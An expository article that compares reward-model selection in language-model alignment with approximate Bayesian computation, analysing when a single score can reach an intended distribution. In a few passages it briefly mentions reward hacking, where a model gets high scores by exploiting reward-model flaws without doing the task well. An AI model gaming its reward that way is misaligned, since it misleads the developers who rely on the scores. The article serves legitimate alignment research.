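# Reward models as insufficient summary statistics in accept-reject alignment

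## What are approximate Bayesian computation and accept-reject alignment?

Accept-reject alignment is a family of methods that improve a language model's behaviour by selecting among its responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a second model scores each one, and developers keep only those with high scores. They can show a selected response to the user, or collect many and train the first model on them. The scorer is usually a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each response a single number meant to track its quality. "Alignment" here means the effort to make an AI system behave as its designers intend.

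Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) is a branch of statistics based on a similar filter. It estimates an unknown quantity by guessing values for it, simulating data under each guess, and keeping the guesses whose simulated data resemble the observed data. Statisticians usually compare a few numbers computed from each data set rather than the whole data sets. Over more than two decades, they have worked out what goes wrong when those numbers omit something relevant or the comparison is too lax. A reward model also reduces everything one might want to know about a response to one number, so it raises the same concerns.

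### ABC step by step

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior* π(θ), a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about an unknown θ before any data arrive. The *likelihood* p(D | θ) gives the probability of a data set D if θ has a particular value. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total comes to one, gives the *posterior*, the distribution of θ in the light of the observed data D_obs:

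π(θ | D_obs) ∝ p(D_obs | θ) π(θ)

Often the likelihood cannot be calculated. A geneticist may have a program that simulates how a population's DNA changes over thousands of generations, but no formula for the probability that the program outputs a particular set of sequences. ABC, which got its name in 2002 from work in population genetics, requires only the program.

The trick rests on ordinary rejection sampling, as Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018), in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, explain. To sample from a distribution f that is hard to draw from, draw from an easier one, g, and accept each draw with probability f/(Kg), where the constant K is large enough that this never exceeds one. If g is the prior and f the posterior, the acceptance probability is proportional to the likelihood. Nobody has to calculate it, because a simulation run at θ reproduces the observed data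 with exactly that probability. One can simply run the simulation and see. In the form that most users would recognise, the procedure goes:

1. Draw a value θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set D from the model at that value.
3. Compute a *summary statistic* S(D), a low-dimensional quantity that stands in for the data.
4. Accept θ if S(D) lies within a *tolerance* h of the observed value S(D_obs). Otherwise discard it and start again.

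The accepted values of θ are a sample from an approximation to the posterior. A smoother variant replaces the yes-or-no test in step 4 with a kernel, a function that makes acceptance less likely as the distance grows.

The tolerance and the statistic are both used because exact matching takes so much computation. Sisson and colleagues illustrate this by estimating the rate at which microscopic impurities occur in a block of steel, given a count of 112 in one slice. With a prior spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 25,000 of roughly 5 million draws reproduced the count exactly, an acceptance rate of 0.5%. Allowing the count to be off by 10 raised the rate to 10.5%, and allowing it to be off by 20 raised it to 20.5%, but the estimated posterior became visibly too wide.

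Matching gets harder still as the data grow. In a second example, with 1,000 continuous observations and four unknowns, comparing the raw data gave accepted values far from the true ones, because almost no simulation resembles the observations in all 1,000 coordinates. Comparing four well-chosen statistics instead gave an accepted sample with the true values in the middle.

### Sufficient statistics

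A statistic is *sufficient* for an unknown if it keeps all the information in the data about that unknown. Formally, the distribution of the data given the value of the statistic does not depend on the unknown.

Coin tosses give a simple example. Let θ be the probability of heads, and suppose that ten tosses produce seven heads. Any particular sequence with t heads has probability θ^t (1−θ)^(10−t), which does not depend on the order of the tosses. Given seven heads, all 120 possible orders are equally probable whatever θ is, so the order carries no further information about θ and the total number of heads is sufficient. With a uniform prior on θ, a simulated run in ABC matches the exact sequence about once in 1,320 tries but matches the number of heads about once in 11, and both filters give exactly the same posterior. The result of the first toss alone is insufficient because it omits the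 information in the other nine.

A statistic is sufficient for a particular unknown under a particular model. The total number of heads is sufficient for θ if the tosses are independent and θ stays fixed, but we can't use it to tell whether the coin became more biased halfway through.

ABC returns the exact posterior when the tolerance is zero and the statistic is sufficient. Otherwise it generally returns an approximation, and an insufficient statistic can leave some error even at zero tolerance.

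### How a reward model learns its score

A reward model's statistic comes from human choices. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is far easier than writing an ideal response or grading one on an absolute scale. The usual statistical model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response y a hidden score r(y) and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

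P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Training fits the function r by maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

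*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers build a reward model by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. The new layer compresses the model's internal representation of a prompt and response, which has 4,096 dimensions in a model such as LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, into one score.

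The same survey points out that comparisons identify only differences between rewards. Adding a constant to every score changes no predicted preference. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt fits the comparisons equally well. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 3 for a poem therefore need not mean the same quality, which matters for some uses of the score.

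### Selecting by score

Let π0(y) be the *base distribution*, the distribution of responses that the model gives to a prompt before any selection, and let π*(y) be the *target distribution*, the one that the designers want. An *acceptance rule* a(r) gives the probability of keeping a response with score r. The kept responses then follow the *accepted distribution*

π0(y) a(r(y)) / Z

where Z is the overall share of responses kept. The identity holds well beyond language models. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) derives it for the settings of an automated controller, along with a useful corollary: selection multiplies the ratio between any two groups by the ratio of their average acceptance probabilities. If confident wrong answers pass twice as often as hesitant correct ones, their odds relative to the correct ones double. Two responses with the same score, on the other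 hand, keep whatever relative frequency they had in the base distribution, which is why a score can reach the target only if it captures everything on which the target and the base distribution differ.

The simplest acceptance rule is a threshold, which keeps every response that scores at least c. The accepted responses follow the base distribution restricted to those scores, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

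*Best-of-N* draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Let F(r) be the share of base responses that score below r. Ignoring ties, a response with score r is kept when the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability F(r)^(N−1). So although best-of-N compares responses with each other, it produces the same distribution as a rule that accepts each response separately with probability a(r) = F(r)^(N−1). This rule accepts one response in N on average. At N = 16, it accepts a response of median score about 1 time in 33,000, and one at the 95th percentile 46% of the time.

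A third rule accepts a response with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where a smaller positive β makes the selection stricter. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, use the form exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among the remaining candidates, estimated in practice from 64 sampled responses. With their default of β = 0.5, a response has a 14% chance of acceptance if it scores one point below the maximum and a 2% chance if it scores two points below. The rule accepts everything as β grows without limit, and accepts only the top remaining scorer as β shrinks to zero, which makes taking the best few of N candidates a special case. They recommend a small β when the reward model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise, though they choose the value by validation results.

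The fourth scheme adds training. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a book on learning from human feedback, describes it in four steps: choose prompts and a reward model, generate responses from the current model, rank them by reward, and fine-tune the model on the top ones. He calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in the field. (AI papers tend to say "rejection sampling" for this or for best-of-N, where a statistician would expect an exact acceptance probability.)

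One undocumented choice is whether to take the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. In Lambert's worked example, which has five prompts with four responses each, taking the five highest scores overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The arbitrary constants cancel out when responses are ranked, or the exponential rule is applied, within a single prompt. But a ranking or threshold across prompts may partly reflect constants that the comparisons did not determine.

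Fine-tuning also adds error, because a real fit only approximates the selected distribution. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* notes that T rounds of filtering and refitting give π0(y) a(r(y))^T, the result of applying the acceptance rule T times, only if each fit reproduces the selected distribution exactly and the rule stays fixed.

### Where current training uses selection

Recent technical reports describe such selection at several stages of model development, though the scorer is increasingly something other than a classic reward model. *GLM-4.5* (2025), on a general-purpose language model, describes sampling from specialised expert models and filtering the samples with correctness checks for questions with objective answers and reward models for subjective ones. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model, describes sampling from a version already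 trained by reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the samples that a reward model ranks best. In a comparison that includes this step, the average score on the OpenCompass benchmarks rises from 75.32 to 76.33. This modest gain is in benchmark performance, not closeness to an intended distribution. In *GLM-5* (2026), the developers reuse the reward functions from reinforcement learning on slide design to filter fine-tuning data.

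Most filtering of code and other checkable work now uses tests. *Marathoner* (2026) describes training an agent on 40,820 task attempts by a stronger model, each of which had to pass every unit test. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a generative reward model, meaning a language model that evaluates candidates against a written rubric, picks one of N possible actions at each step of a software agent's attempt. The finished attempt enters the training set only if it also passes a final check. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a judging model that compares candidate responses in pairs against a checklist covering factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style.

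Distrust of the learned score explains part of the shift. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the development of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reports that its developers avoided neural reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning because of reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. They still used rejection sampling afterwards to help build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional scalar reward models by having the model itself judge attempts using rubrics. The comparison with ABC still applies to selection by these methods, because a test suite's pass-or-fail result is also a summary statistic, and a rubric judge that names a winner compresses its evaluation too.

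### The correspondence and where it breaks

| ABC | Accept-reject alignment |
|---|---|
| Prior π(θ) | Base distribution π0(y) |
| Parameter θ | Response y |
| Data set D | Full judgement of the response |
| Summary statistic S(D) | Score r(y) |
| Tolerance h, or kernel | Acceptance rule a(r) |
| Approximate posterior | Accepted distribution |
| Exact posterior | Target distribution π*(y) |

The "full judgement" in the third row is everything a careful evaluator with unlimited time would note about a response: whether it is true, whether it could hurt someone, whether it answers the question, and how it reads. An ABC analyst has the complete data set and chooses to discard most of it, but in alignment nobody writes the full judgement down, and the reward model computes the score directly from the text.

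Three differences limit how much of ABC carries over to alignment. ABC's test is two-sided, so a simulated count of 200 fails against an observed 112 just as a count of 20 does. An alignment threshold is one-sided, so any score above it passes, even if the response earned that score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. ABC users also commonly pick statistics from their knowledge of the model, whereas a reward model is estimated from a finite set of human choices. Finally, the formula for a count or a quantile holds for any data set, but a reward model can be wrong about responses unlike those it learned from. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that their reward model agreed with held-out human preferences 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on assistant dialogues.

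The third difference is that alignment has no observed data set. In ABC, S(D_obs) is computed from real observations, and a smaller tolerance means that accepted simulations match it more closely. Designers who raise an alignment threshold have no observation to match, so they must decide how strict to be.

The nearest precedent for the comparison is Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the base model as a prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the aligned model as the posterior:

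π(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is also the distribution that the exponential acceptance rule produces. They derive it from reinforcement learning, where the standard objective is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. Up to a constant, the objective equals −β times the KL divergence from the trained model to the posterior above, so maximising it moves the trained model towards that posterior. Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect.

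Korbak and colleagues also list filtering as the simplest way to sample from such a posterior, and they distinguish two ways to fail, specifying the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. They acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want, but take its training as given, so in their account the reward defines the posterior. In ABC, by contrast, the posterior exists independently of any statistic, so one can ask how much of it is preserved when a few numbers replace the data. No published work appears to fully address this question for reward models, and any answer has to be inferred from results that the two fields proved separately.

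## How do insufficient statistics and loose tolerances distort approximate Bayesian computation?

ABC departs from the exact posterior in two places. Comparing summary statistics instead of whole data sets changes the target from π(θ | D_obs) to π(θ | s_obs), where s_obs is the observed value of the statistic. Accepting simulations whose statistics are close but not equal to s_obs then blurs π(θ | s_obs). A smaller tolerance reduces the blur but requires more computation, and it cannot recover information that the statistic left out.

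Let K_h be the kernel that sets the acceptance probability and p(s | θ) the density of the statistic in data simulated at θ. The accepted values follow

π_ABC(θ | s_obs) ∝ π(θ) ∫ K_h(s − s_obs) p(s | θ) ds

As h goes to zero, the kernel narrows to a spike at s_obs, the integral becomes p(s_obs | θ), and the output becomes π(θ | s_obs).

### Both errors in one example

Sisson and colleagues work through a case where both errors have a formula. The data are n observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known variance σ². The mean of all n observations would be sufficient, but suppose that the analyst uses the mean of only a share ω of them, with a normal kernel of standard deviation h. The likelihood that ABC uses for θ then has variance

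σ²/(ωn) + h²

instead of σ²/n. With a flat prior, this is also the variance of the posterior. Setting σ²/n = 1 gives:

| Share of observations used, ω | Tolerance h | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (exact) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

With half the data and a tolerance of h = 0.5, the posterior variance is 2.25. Reducing the tolerance to zero only lowers it to 2. The posterior is also centred in the wrong place, at the mean of the half that the analyst used.

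The error from the tolerance is easier to correct afterwards than the error from the statistic. The analyst chose h, so in large samples they can rescale the accepted values to remove h² from the variance. Correcting for the statistic would require knowing ω, and in realistic problems, where the likelihood can't be calculated, there is usually no way to find out how much information the statistic lost.

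Some insufficient statistics are much worse than others. Thornton, Li and Xie (2017), in *An effective likelihood-free approximate computing method with statistical inferential guarantees*, estimate the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. No summary shorter than the full list of observations is sufficient. At any tolerance and sample size, ABC with the sample mean and ABC with the sample median give different posteriors, and neither is exact. The sample mean does far worse because the average of any number of Cauchy observations has the same distribution as a single observation, so the posterior based on it is as wide after a million observations as after one. The median retains about 81% of the information in a large sample, which corresponds to ω = 0.81 in the normal example.

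### How the error grows with the tolerance

For a single statistic, a short expansion shows how fast the tolerance error grows. Substituting u = (s_obs − s)/h turns the integral above into ∫ K(u) p(s_obs − uh | θ) du, where K is the kernel at unit width. Now expand p around s_obs:

p(s_obs − uh | θ) = p(s_obs | θ) − uh p′(s_obs | θ) + ½u²h² p″(s_obs | θ) − …

The kernel integrates to one, so the first term gives the correct likelihood of the statistic. The kernel is also symmetric, so the second term averages to zero. This leaves

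p_ABC(s_obs | θ) ≈ p(s_obs | θ) + ½h²σ_K² p″(s_obs | θ)

where σ_K² is the variance of K. Halving a small tolerance therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. Where the density curves downwards, as it does near a peak, p″ is negative and the blur lowers the likelihood. Further out, where the density curves upwards, the blur raises it. The usual result is a posterior that is too wide.

The steel example isolates this effect, because the number of inclusions is sufficient for the unknown rate. Sisson and colleagues show that the ABC output there is exactly an average of the posteriors for every count within the tolerance, weighted by each count's probability under the prior. The acceptance rate rises in proportion to the number of counts allowed, so these counts are about equally probable. A tolerance of 20 therefore mixes the 41 posteriors for 92 to 132 inclusions in nearly equal parts.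 The model's Poisson distribution for the count implies that the posterior's standard deviation is about 15% too large at a tolerance of 10 and 50% too large at 20.

A loose tolerance can also shift the estimate. In another of their examples, the data are a single observation of 2 from an exponential distribution with unknown rate θ, and the prior is a gamma distribution with shape and rate both 1.2. The exact posterior mean is 0.69. If simulated values are accepted whenever they fall within h of the observation, their formula gives a mean of 0.75 at h = 0.91 and 1.03 at h = 1.8. Accepting this range of values amounts to averaging the density over it. Because an exponential density curves upwards everywhere, the averaging raises the likelihood of every rate, but it raises the likelihood of high rates proportionally more.

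Reducing the tolerance h requires many more simulations when there are many statistics. Once h is small compared with the natural variation of k statistics, the acceptance rate falls roughly as h^k. Halving h doubles the number of simulations needed with one statistic and multiplies it by 1,024 with ten statistics. An analyst who adds statistics to keep more information must therefore usually accept a looser tolerance. Sisson and colleagues conclude that a short insufficient statistic can give a better approximation than a long sufficient one.

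### Exact answers for a different model

Another way to understand the tolerance comes from Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results under the assumption of model error*. Suppose that the observed data equal the simulator's output at the best parameter value plus an independent error with density π_ε. Draw θ from the prior, simulate a data set X, and accept θ with probability π_ε(D_obs − X)/c, where the constant c keeps the probability from exceeding one. The chance of accepting a particular θ is

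(1/c) ∫ π_ε(D_obs − x) p(x | θ) dx

The integral is the likelihood of the observed data under the model with the added error, so the accepted values are exact draws from that model's posterior. Wilkinson writes that ABC "gives exact inference, but for the wrong model".

On this view, choosing an acceptance rule means making an assumption about error. With a yes-or-no tolerance, the assumption is that the error is uniform over the accepted region and never falls outside it. In the normal example, h² is the variance of a normal error added to the statistic.

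Wilkinson applies this to one of the first ABC analyses, a 1999 study by Pritchard and colleagues of 445 Y chromosomes. They summarised the data by three statistics and accepted simulations within 10% of each. One statistic was the number of distinct haplotypes (combinations of genetic variants), observed to be 316. Their posterior is exact under the assumption that the true number was equally likely to be anything from 284 to 348, which is an odd assumption to make about a count. But when measurements have a known error, an analyst can choose the kernel to match it, and the tolerance then introduces no inaccuracy.

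The result also explains why Beaumont and colleagues found in 2002, using the same data, that a smooth kernel gave more accurate results than a yes-or-no cut-off at the same h. The smooth kernel implies an error variance of h²/5, compared with h²/3 for the cut-off, so the smooth kernel was a stricter filter.

Wilkinson's theorem covers only the tolerance. When the analyst compares summary statistics, the theorem identifies the error assumed on the statistic but, as Wilkinson acknowledges, does not show what is lost by not using the full data.

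### When an insufficient statistic still finds the truth

Whether the lost information matters depends on what the analyst wants from the posterior. Frazier, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, ask what happens as the data set grows, if the model is correct and a single true value θ₀ generated the data. They prove that the ABC posterior concentrates on θ₀, so that the probability of any region that excludes a neighbourhood of θ₀ goes to zero, under four main conditions:

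- The statistic of data simulated at θ settles down to a fixed limit b(θ) as the data set grows.
- The prior gives enough probability to parameter values whose limits are close to b(θ₀).
- The function b is continuous, and different parameter values have different limits.
- The tolerance shrinks to zero as the data set grows.

The conditions do not require the summary to be sufficient. The mean of half the observations meets them because it converges to θ, and so does the median of Cauchy data. The mean of Cauchy data fails the first condition because it does not converge to a fixed value as the sample grows.

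Their own example illustrates the third condition. In a moving-average model, each value in a time series is a fresh random shock plus θ₁ times the previous shock and θ₂ times the one before that. The statistics are the variance of the series and its covariances at lags of one and two steps. If the shocks have variance one, the limits are 1 + θ₁² + θ₂², θ₁(1 + θ₂) and θ₂, which together determine both unknowns. An analyst who used the variance alone could learn only θ₁² + θ₂². The posterior would settle on a whole curve of parameter values, however long the series. (Choosing between models needs more again, since a statistic that is sufficient within each of two models may not be sufficient for telling them apart.)

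An insufficient statistic can be harmless to someone who wants a point estimate and has plenty of data, because the estimate is less precise but still converges on the right value. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants the posterior itself. In the normal example with ω = 0.5 and zero tolerance, the ABC posterior and the exact posterior both narrow around θ₀ as n grows, but the ABC variance is always twice the exact one. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the ABC posterior averages ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, for every n.

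How small the tolerance must be also depends on the purpose. A credible set is a region that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, and its coverage is how often it contains the true value over repeated data sets. Frazier, Martin and colleagues compare the tolerance with the random error in the statistic, which typically shrinks as 1/√n. If the tolerance shrinks more slowly than this error, the posterior becomes flat over a region whose size depends on the tolerance, and the coverage of a 95% credible set goes to 100%. If the two shrink at the same rate, the coverage is wrong in a way that depends on their ratio. Credible sets have the stated coverage only if the tolerance shrinks faster than the error.

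The posterior mean can be accurate at a larger tolerance than accurate uncertainty requires. For one parameter and one statistic, the square of the tolerance only needs to shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, that suggests a tolerance well below 0.1 for an accurate estimate and well below 0.01 for accurate uncertainty, leaving aside constants. These results also cast doubt on the common advice to make the tolerance as small as computing resources allow. Once the tolerance is well below the statistic's own random error, reducing it further may bring no benefit.

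### When no parameter value can match the data

These guarantees assume that some parameter value can reproduce the observed statistic. *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025) describes this as unlikely in practice, because the processes studied with ABC are too complex to model exactly.

*Model Misspecification in ABC* (Frazier, Robert and Rousseau, 2019) analyses what happens when the assumption fails. Let b₀ be the limit of the observed statistic, and let ε* be the smallest distance between b₀ and b(θ) over all parameter values. The model is *incompatible* with the statistic if ε* is greater than zero. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) explains that a wrong model can still be compatible, because it may match well-chosen statistics even if it fails to reproduce the full data.

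Under incompatibility, the ABC posterior can still concentrate on the single θ whose limit b(θ) lies closest to b₀, but which θ is closest depends on how the analyst measures distance. Suppose the model implies that two statistics both converge to θ, but in the observed data one converges to 1 and the other to −1. Euclidean distance selects θ = 0, while a distance that gives the first statistic nine times the weight in the sum of squares selects θ = 0.8. If the model were correct, the two statistics would converge to the same value, and the weights would not affect where the posterior concentrates.

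When no parameter value typically produces a statistic closer than ε*, reducing the tolerance below ε* can do harm, because only rare random deviations then pass the test. The resulting collapse in the acceptance rate is one basis for tests of incompatibility. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau give an example with the same structure of two conflicting statistics, in which the random variation in the simulated statistics depends on θ. If the variance at θ = 0.5 is at least three times the variance at θ = 0, a tolerance that goes to zero makes values near 0.5 overwhelmingly more probable than values near 0. Although 0 is the closest match, simulations near 0.5 are noisy enough to reach the target by chance. To avoid this, the tolerance has to approach ε* rather than zero, but ε* is unknown in practice.

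Even with a suitable tolerance, the posterior also does not approach a normal shape, and its credible sets can have any level of coverage.

Even when no parameter value reproduces the observed statistics, the closest match can be a sensible estimate. Kelly and colleagues fit a moving-average model with one unknown, θ, to data from a different process, whose values are uncorrelated but vary in volatility. They use two statistics, the variance and the covariance between neighbouring values, which converge to 1 + θ² and θ under the assumed model but to about 0.0007 and 0 under the real process. No θ gives a variance below 1, so the model is incompatible with the observed statistics. ABC with Euclidean distance still concentrates around θ = 0, which correctly reflects the lack of correlation between neighbours. With the same statistics, Bayesian synthetic likelihood, a related method that measures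 the mismatch relative to the statistics' estimated covariance, produces a posterior with several peaks away from zero.

### Why regression adjustment fails

ABC users often correct for a loose tolerance by *regression adjustment*. They fit a line to the accepted draws that relates θ to the simulated statistic, and then slide each draw along the line to where the observed statistic lies:

adjusted θᵢ = θᵢ − β̂(sᵢ − s_obs)

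Here sᵢ is the statistic simulated with θᵢ, and β̂ is the fitted slope (a vector of slopes if there are several statistics). If the model is compatible, the accepted statistics surround s_obs and the correction is small. If it is incompatible, no parameter value closes the gap between the simulated and observed statistics, and the line has to extend across that gap into a region with hardly any simulations. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau prove that the adjusted posterior concentrates on θ* − β₀(b(θ*) − b₀), where θ* is the closest match and β₀ is the limit of the fitted slope. This value generally differs from θ*, need not be the best match by any distance, and can even lie outside the range of allowed parameter values. Adjusting with a curve instead of a line has the same problem.

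They test this on data from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, 2 or 3. The assumed model has an unknown mean θ but fixes the variance at 1, so it is correctly specified only when the true variance is 1. The statistics are the sample mean and variance, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 25. For each true variance, they generate 1,000 data sets of 100 observations. For each data set, they simulate 25,000 others from the model and accept the closest 1%. The table gives the percentage of 95% credible sets that contain the true mean.

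| True variance | Accept-reject ABC | Linear adjustment | Neural-network adjustment | Modified linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 71.7% | 72.9% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 41.9% | 70.7% |

Their modified version shifts the draws towards a statistic simulated at the ABC posterior mean instead of the observed statistic.

Some of the lost coverage comes from the model's wrong variance and would occur without any shift. When the true variance is 3, the mean of 100 observations has a standard deviation of 0.17, but the model assumes 0.10. The linear adjustment gives intervals with an average length of 0.38, which would contain the truth about 73% of the time if they were centred on the sample mean. That is close to the result for the modified adjustment. The further drop to 46% is consistent with the ordinary adjustment also moving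 the centre. Accept-reject ABC does better largely because its loose tolerance gives wider intervals, averaging 0.62 in length, which mask much of the effect of the understated variance.

### When leaving information out helps

The sample variance was unnecessary in this example because the sample mean alone is sufficient for θ under the assumed model. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau note that the misspecification would have had little effect if only the mean had been used. They add that analysts seldom know enough about how their model is wrong to choose statistics this way in advance.

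Sisson and colleagues give a smaller example, with five observed counts of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. A Poisson model has one unknown parameter, which is both its mean and its variance, and the sample mean is sufficient for it. Here the sample mean is 1 and the sample variance is 5, so they imply very different values of the parameter. At zero tolerance, adding the sample standard deviation as a second statistic changes nothing, because an exact match on the mean already fixes the posterior. At a tolerance of 0.3, the mean no longer has to match exactly, so the standard deviation shifts the posterior clearly towards higher values.

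Kelly and colleagues argue that insufficient statistics can be an advantage if the information they lose concerns features that the model was never meant to explain. The median, for instance, discards the size of extreme observations, which protects an estimate from a few corrupted ones. They cite an example by Doksum and Lo in which the posterior given the full data does not concentrate on the truth, but a posterior given suitable statistics does.

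Wilkinson similarly argues that if an analyst chooses the statistic on good physical grounds, π(θ | s_obs) can be the target in its own right, not just an approximation. But a statistic can be informative about the parameters for the wrong reasons. He mentions simulators of systems that change over time, designed to reproduce the general pattern of the changes but not their exact timing. A sum of squared differences between simulated and observed series is sensitive to timing. Using it will narrow the posterior, so the analyst appears to have learned something about the parameters, but the narrowing depends on timing that the simulator was not designed to reproduce.

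## When can acceptance on a single score produce the intended distribution?

For a single prompt, selecting on a score changes how often each score occurs, but not the relative frequencies of responses with the same score. Selection can therefore produce the target distribution only if the base model's responses at each score are already in the same proportions as in the target. The algebra is standard, but reading it as a test of whether a reward model is a sufficient statistic is an inference from combining ABC and alignment research.

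### The reachability condition

Let p0(r) be the probability that a base response scores r, and let π0(y | r) be the distribution of responses among those with that score. Then

π0(y) = p0(r) π0(y | r), where r = r(y)

An acceptance rule multiplies this by a(r)/Z, which gives the accepted distribution

[p0(r) a(r) / Z] π0(y | r)

The rule changes only the first factor. If a third of the base model's responses with a score of 2.5 are false, a third of the accepted responses with that score are also false, however strict the rule is.

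The target splits in the same way, into p*(r) π*(y | r). The accepted distribution can equal the target only if π*(y | r) = π0(y | r) at every score that occurs in the target. Equivalently, the *density ratio* π*(y)/π0(y), the factor by which selection has to multiply each response's probability, must be the same for all responses with the same score.

This is the same sense of sufficiency as in ABC. Here the data are one response, and the unknown is whether it came from the base or the target distribution.

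Exact rejection sampling also requires the ratio of the target density to the base model's density to be bounded. Acceptance probabilities can't exceed one, so selection can make a response at most 1/Z times as probable as before, where Z is the average acceptance rate. If the target makes some response M times as probable, the average acceptance rate can be at most 1/M. No selection rule can produce a target that includes a response the base model never gives.

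### One number can be enough

A single number can satisfy this condition. If the score is the density ratio, accepting each response with probability proportional to its score gives exactly the target distribution. Any one-to-one function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, works equally well with a suitable acceptance rule. Such a score discards almost everything about a response, including its topic and wording, but that information isn't needed because the base model already produces equally scored responses in the right relative proportions.

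Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, describe a case in which the right number has a simple meaning. They treat the base model as a prior over responses and define the probability that a response is good, P(good | y), as a function of its reward. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of responses given that they are good is

π*(y) = π0(y) P(good | y) / P(good)

If this is the target, the density ratio is P(good | y) divided by a constant. A score equal to the true probability that each response is good would be sufficient, and accepting each response with that probability would produce the target distribution exactly. A reward model trained on preferences may not learn anything close to this probability.

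### An example with four kinds of answer

Suppose answers to a prompt are either honest or wrong, and either polished or plain. The designers want only honest answers, half of them polished and half plain.

| Kind of answer | Base distribution | Target distribution | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, polished | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Honest, plain | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, polished | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
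| Wrong, plain | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the reward model detects only polish, and scores polished answers 1 and plain answers 0. Some polished answers have a density ratio of 2.5 and others have a ratio of 0, so the score is insufficient. Two thirds of the polished answers and two sevenths of the plain ones are honest. No acceptance rule based on polish can change either share.

A score of 1 for honest answers and 0 for wrong ones would also be a single number with two possible values. Accepting every answer that scores 1 would produce the target distribution exactly and accept 40% of answers, the maximum for M = 2.5.

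### Splitting the distance into two errors

KL divergence separates what a better acceptance rule could fix from what it couldn't. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the target and the accepted distribution turns their two factors into two terms. Averaging over the target then gives

KL(π* ‖ accepted) = KL(p*(r) ‖ accepted scores) + average over π* of KL(π*(y | r) ‖ π0(y | r))

The first term is the *acceptance error*, which compares the two distributions of scores. The second is the *insufficiency error*, which compares the responses within each score and does not depend on the acceptance rule.

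The rule a(r) ∝ p*(r)/p0(r) removes the acceptance error. This is the average density ratio among base responses with score r, so the best a rule can do is treat each response like the average response with its score. (If this ratio is unbounded, capping it at a high enough value brings the acceptance error as close to zero as desired, provided that the KL divergence between the target and base scores is finite.)

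In the example, 50% of answers in the target are polished, compared with 30% in the base distribution. The best rule keeps every polished answer and three in seven plain answers. The next table compares this rule with some alternatives, with distances in nats.

| Rule | Honest answers | Acceptance error | Insufficiency error | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 40% | 0.087 | 0.829 | 0.916 |
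| Keep polished answers and 3 in 7 plain ones | 48% | 0 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Keep only polished answers | 67% | infinite | 0.829 | infinite |
| Keep only honest answers (needs another score) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best acceptance rule based on polish alone removes less than a tenth of the distance to the target. Keeping only polished answers raises the share of honest answers from 40% to 67%, but it also removes the honest, plain answers that make up half of the target. KL(π* ‖ accepted) is then infinite, as it is whenever selection removes something the target contains.

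The acceptance error is like the error from ABC's tolerance, and the insufficiency error is like the error that remains when the tolerance is zero. But more computation alone can't remove the acceptance error, because designers also need to know p*(r), the distribution of scores that the intended responses would receive.

Measuring KL divergence in the other direction would be less useful here because KL(accepted ‖ π*) is infinite if any wrong answers pass, whether they are one in a million or half of the total. Dymetman (2026) proves a similar asymmetry for pass-or-fail rewards in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. As β shrinks, the exponential rule's distribution approaches the base model restricted to passing responses when measured by KL(restricted ‖ exponential), but KL(exponential ‖ restricted) is infinite for every positive β.

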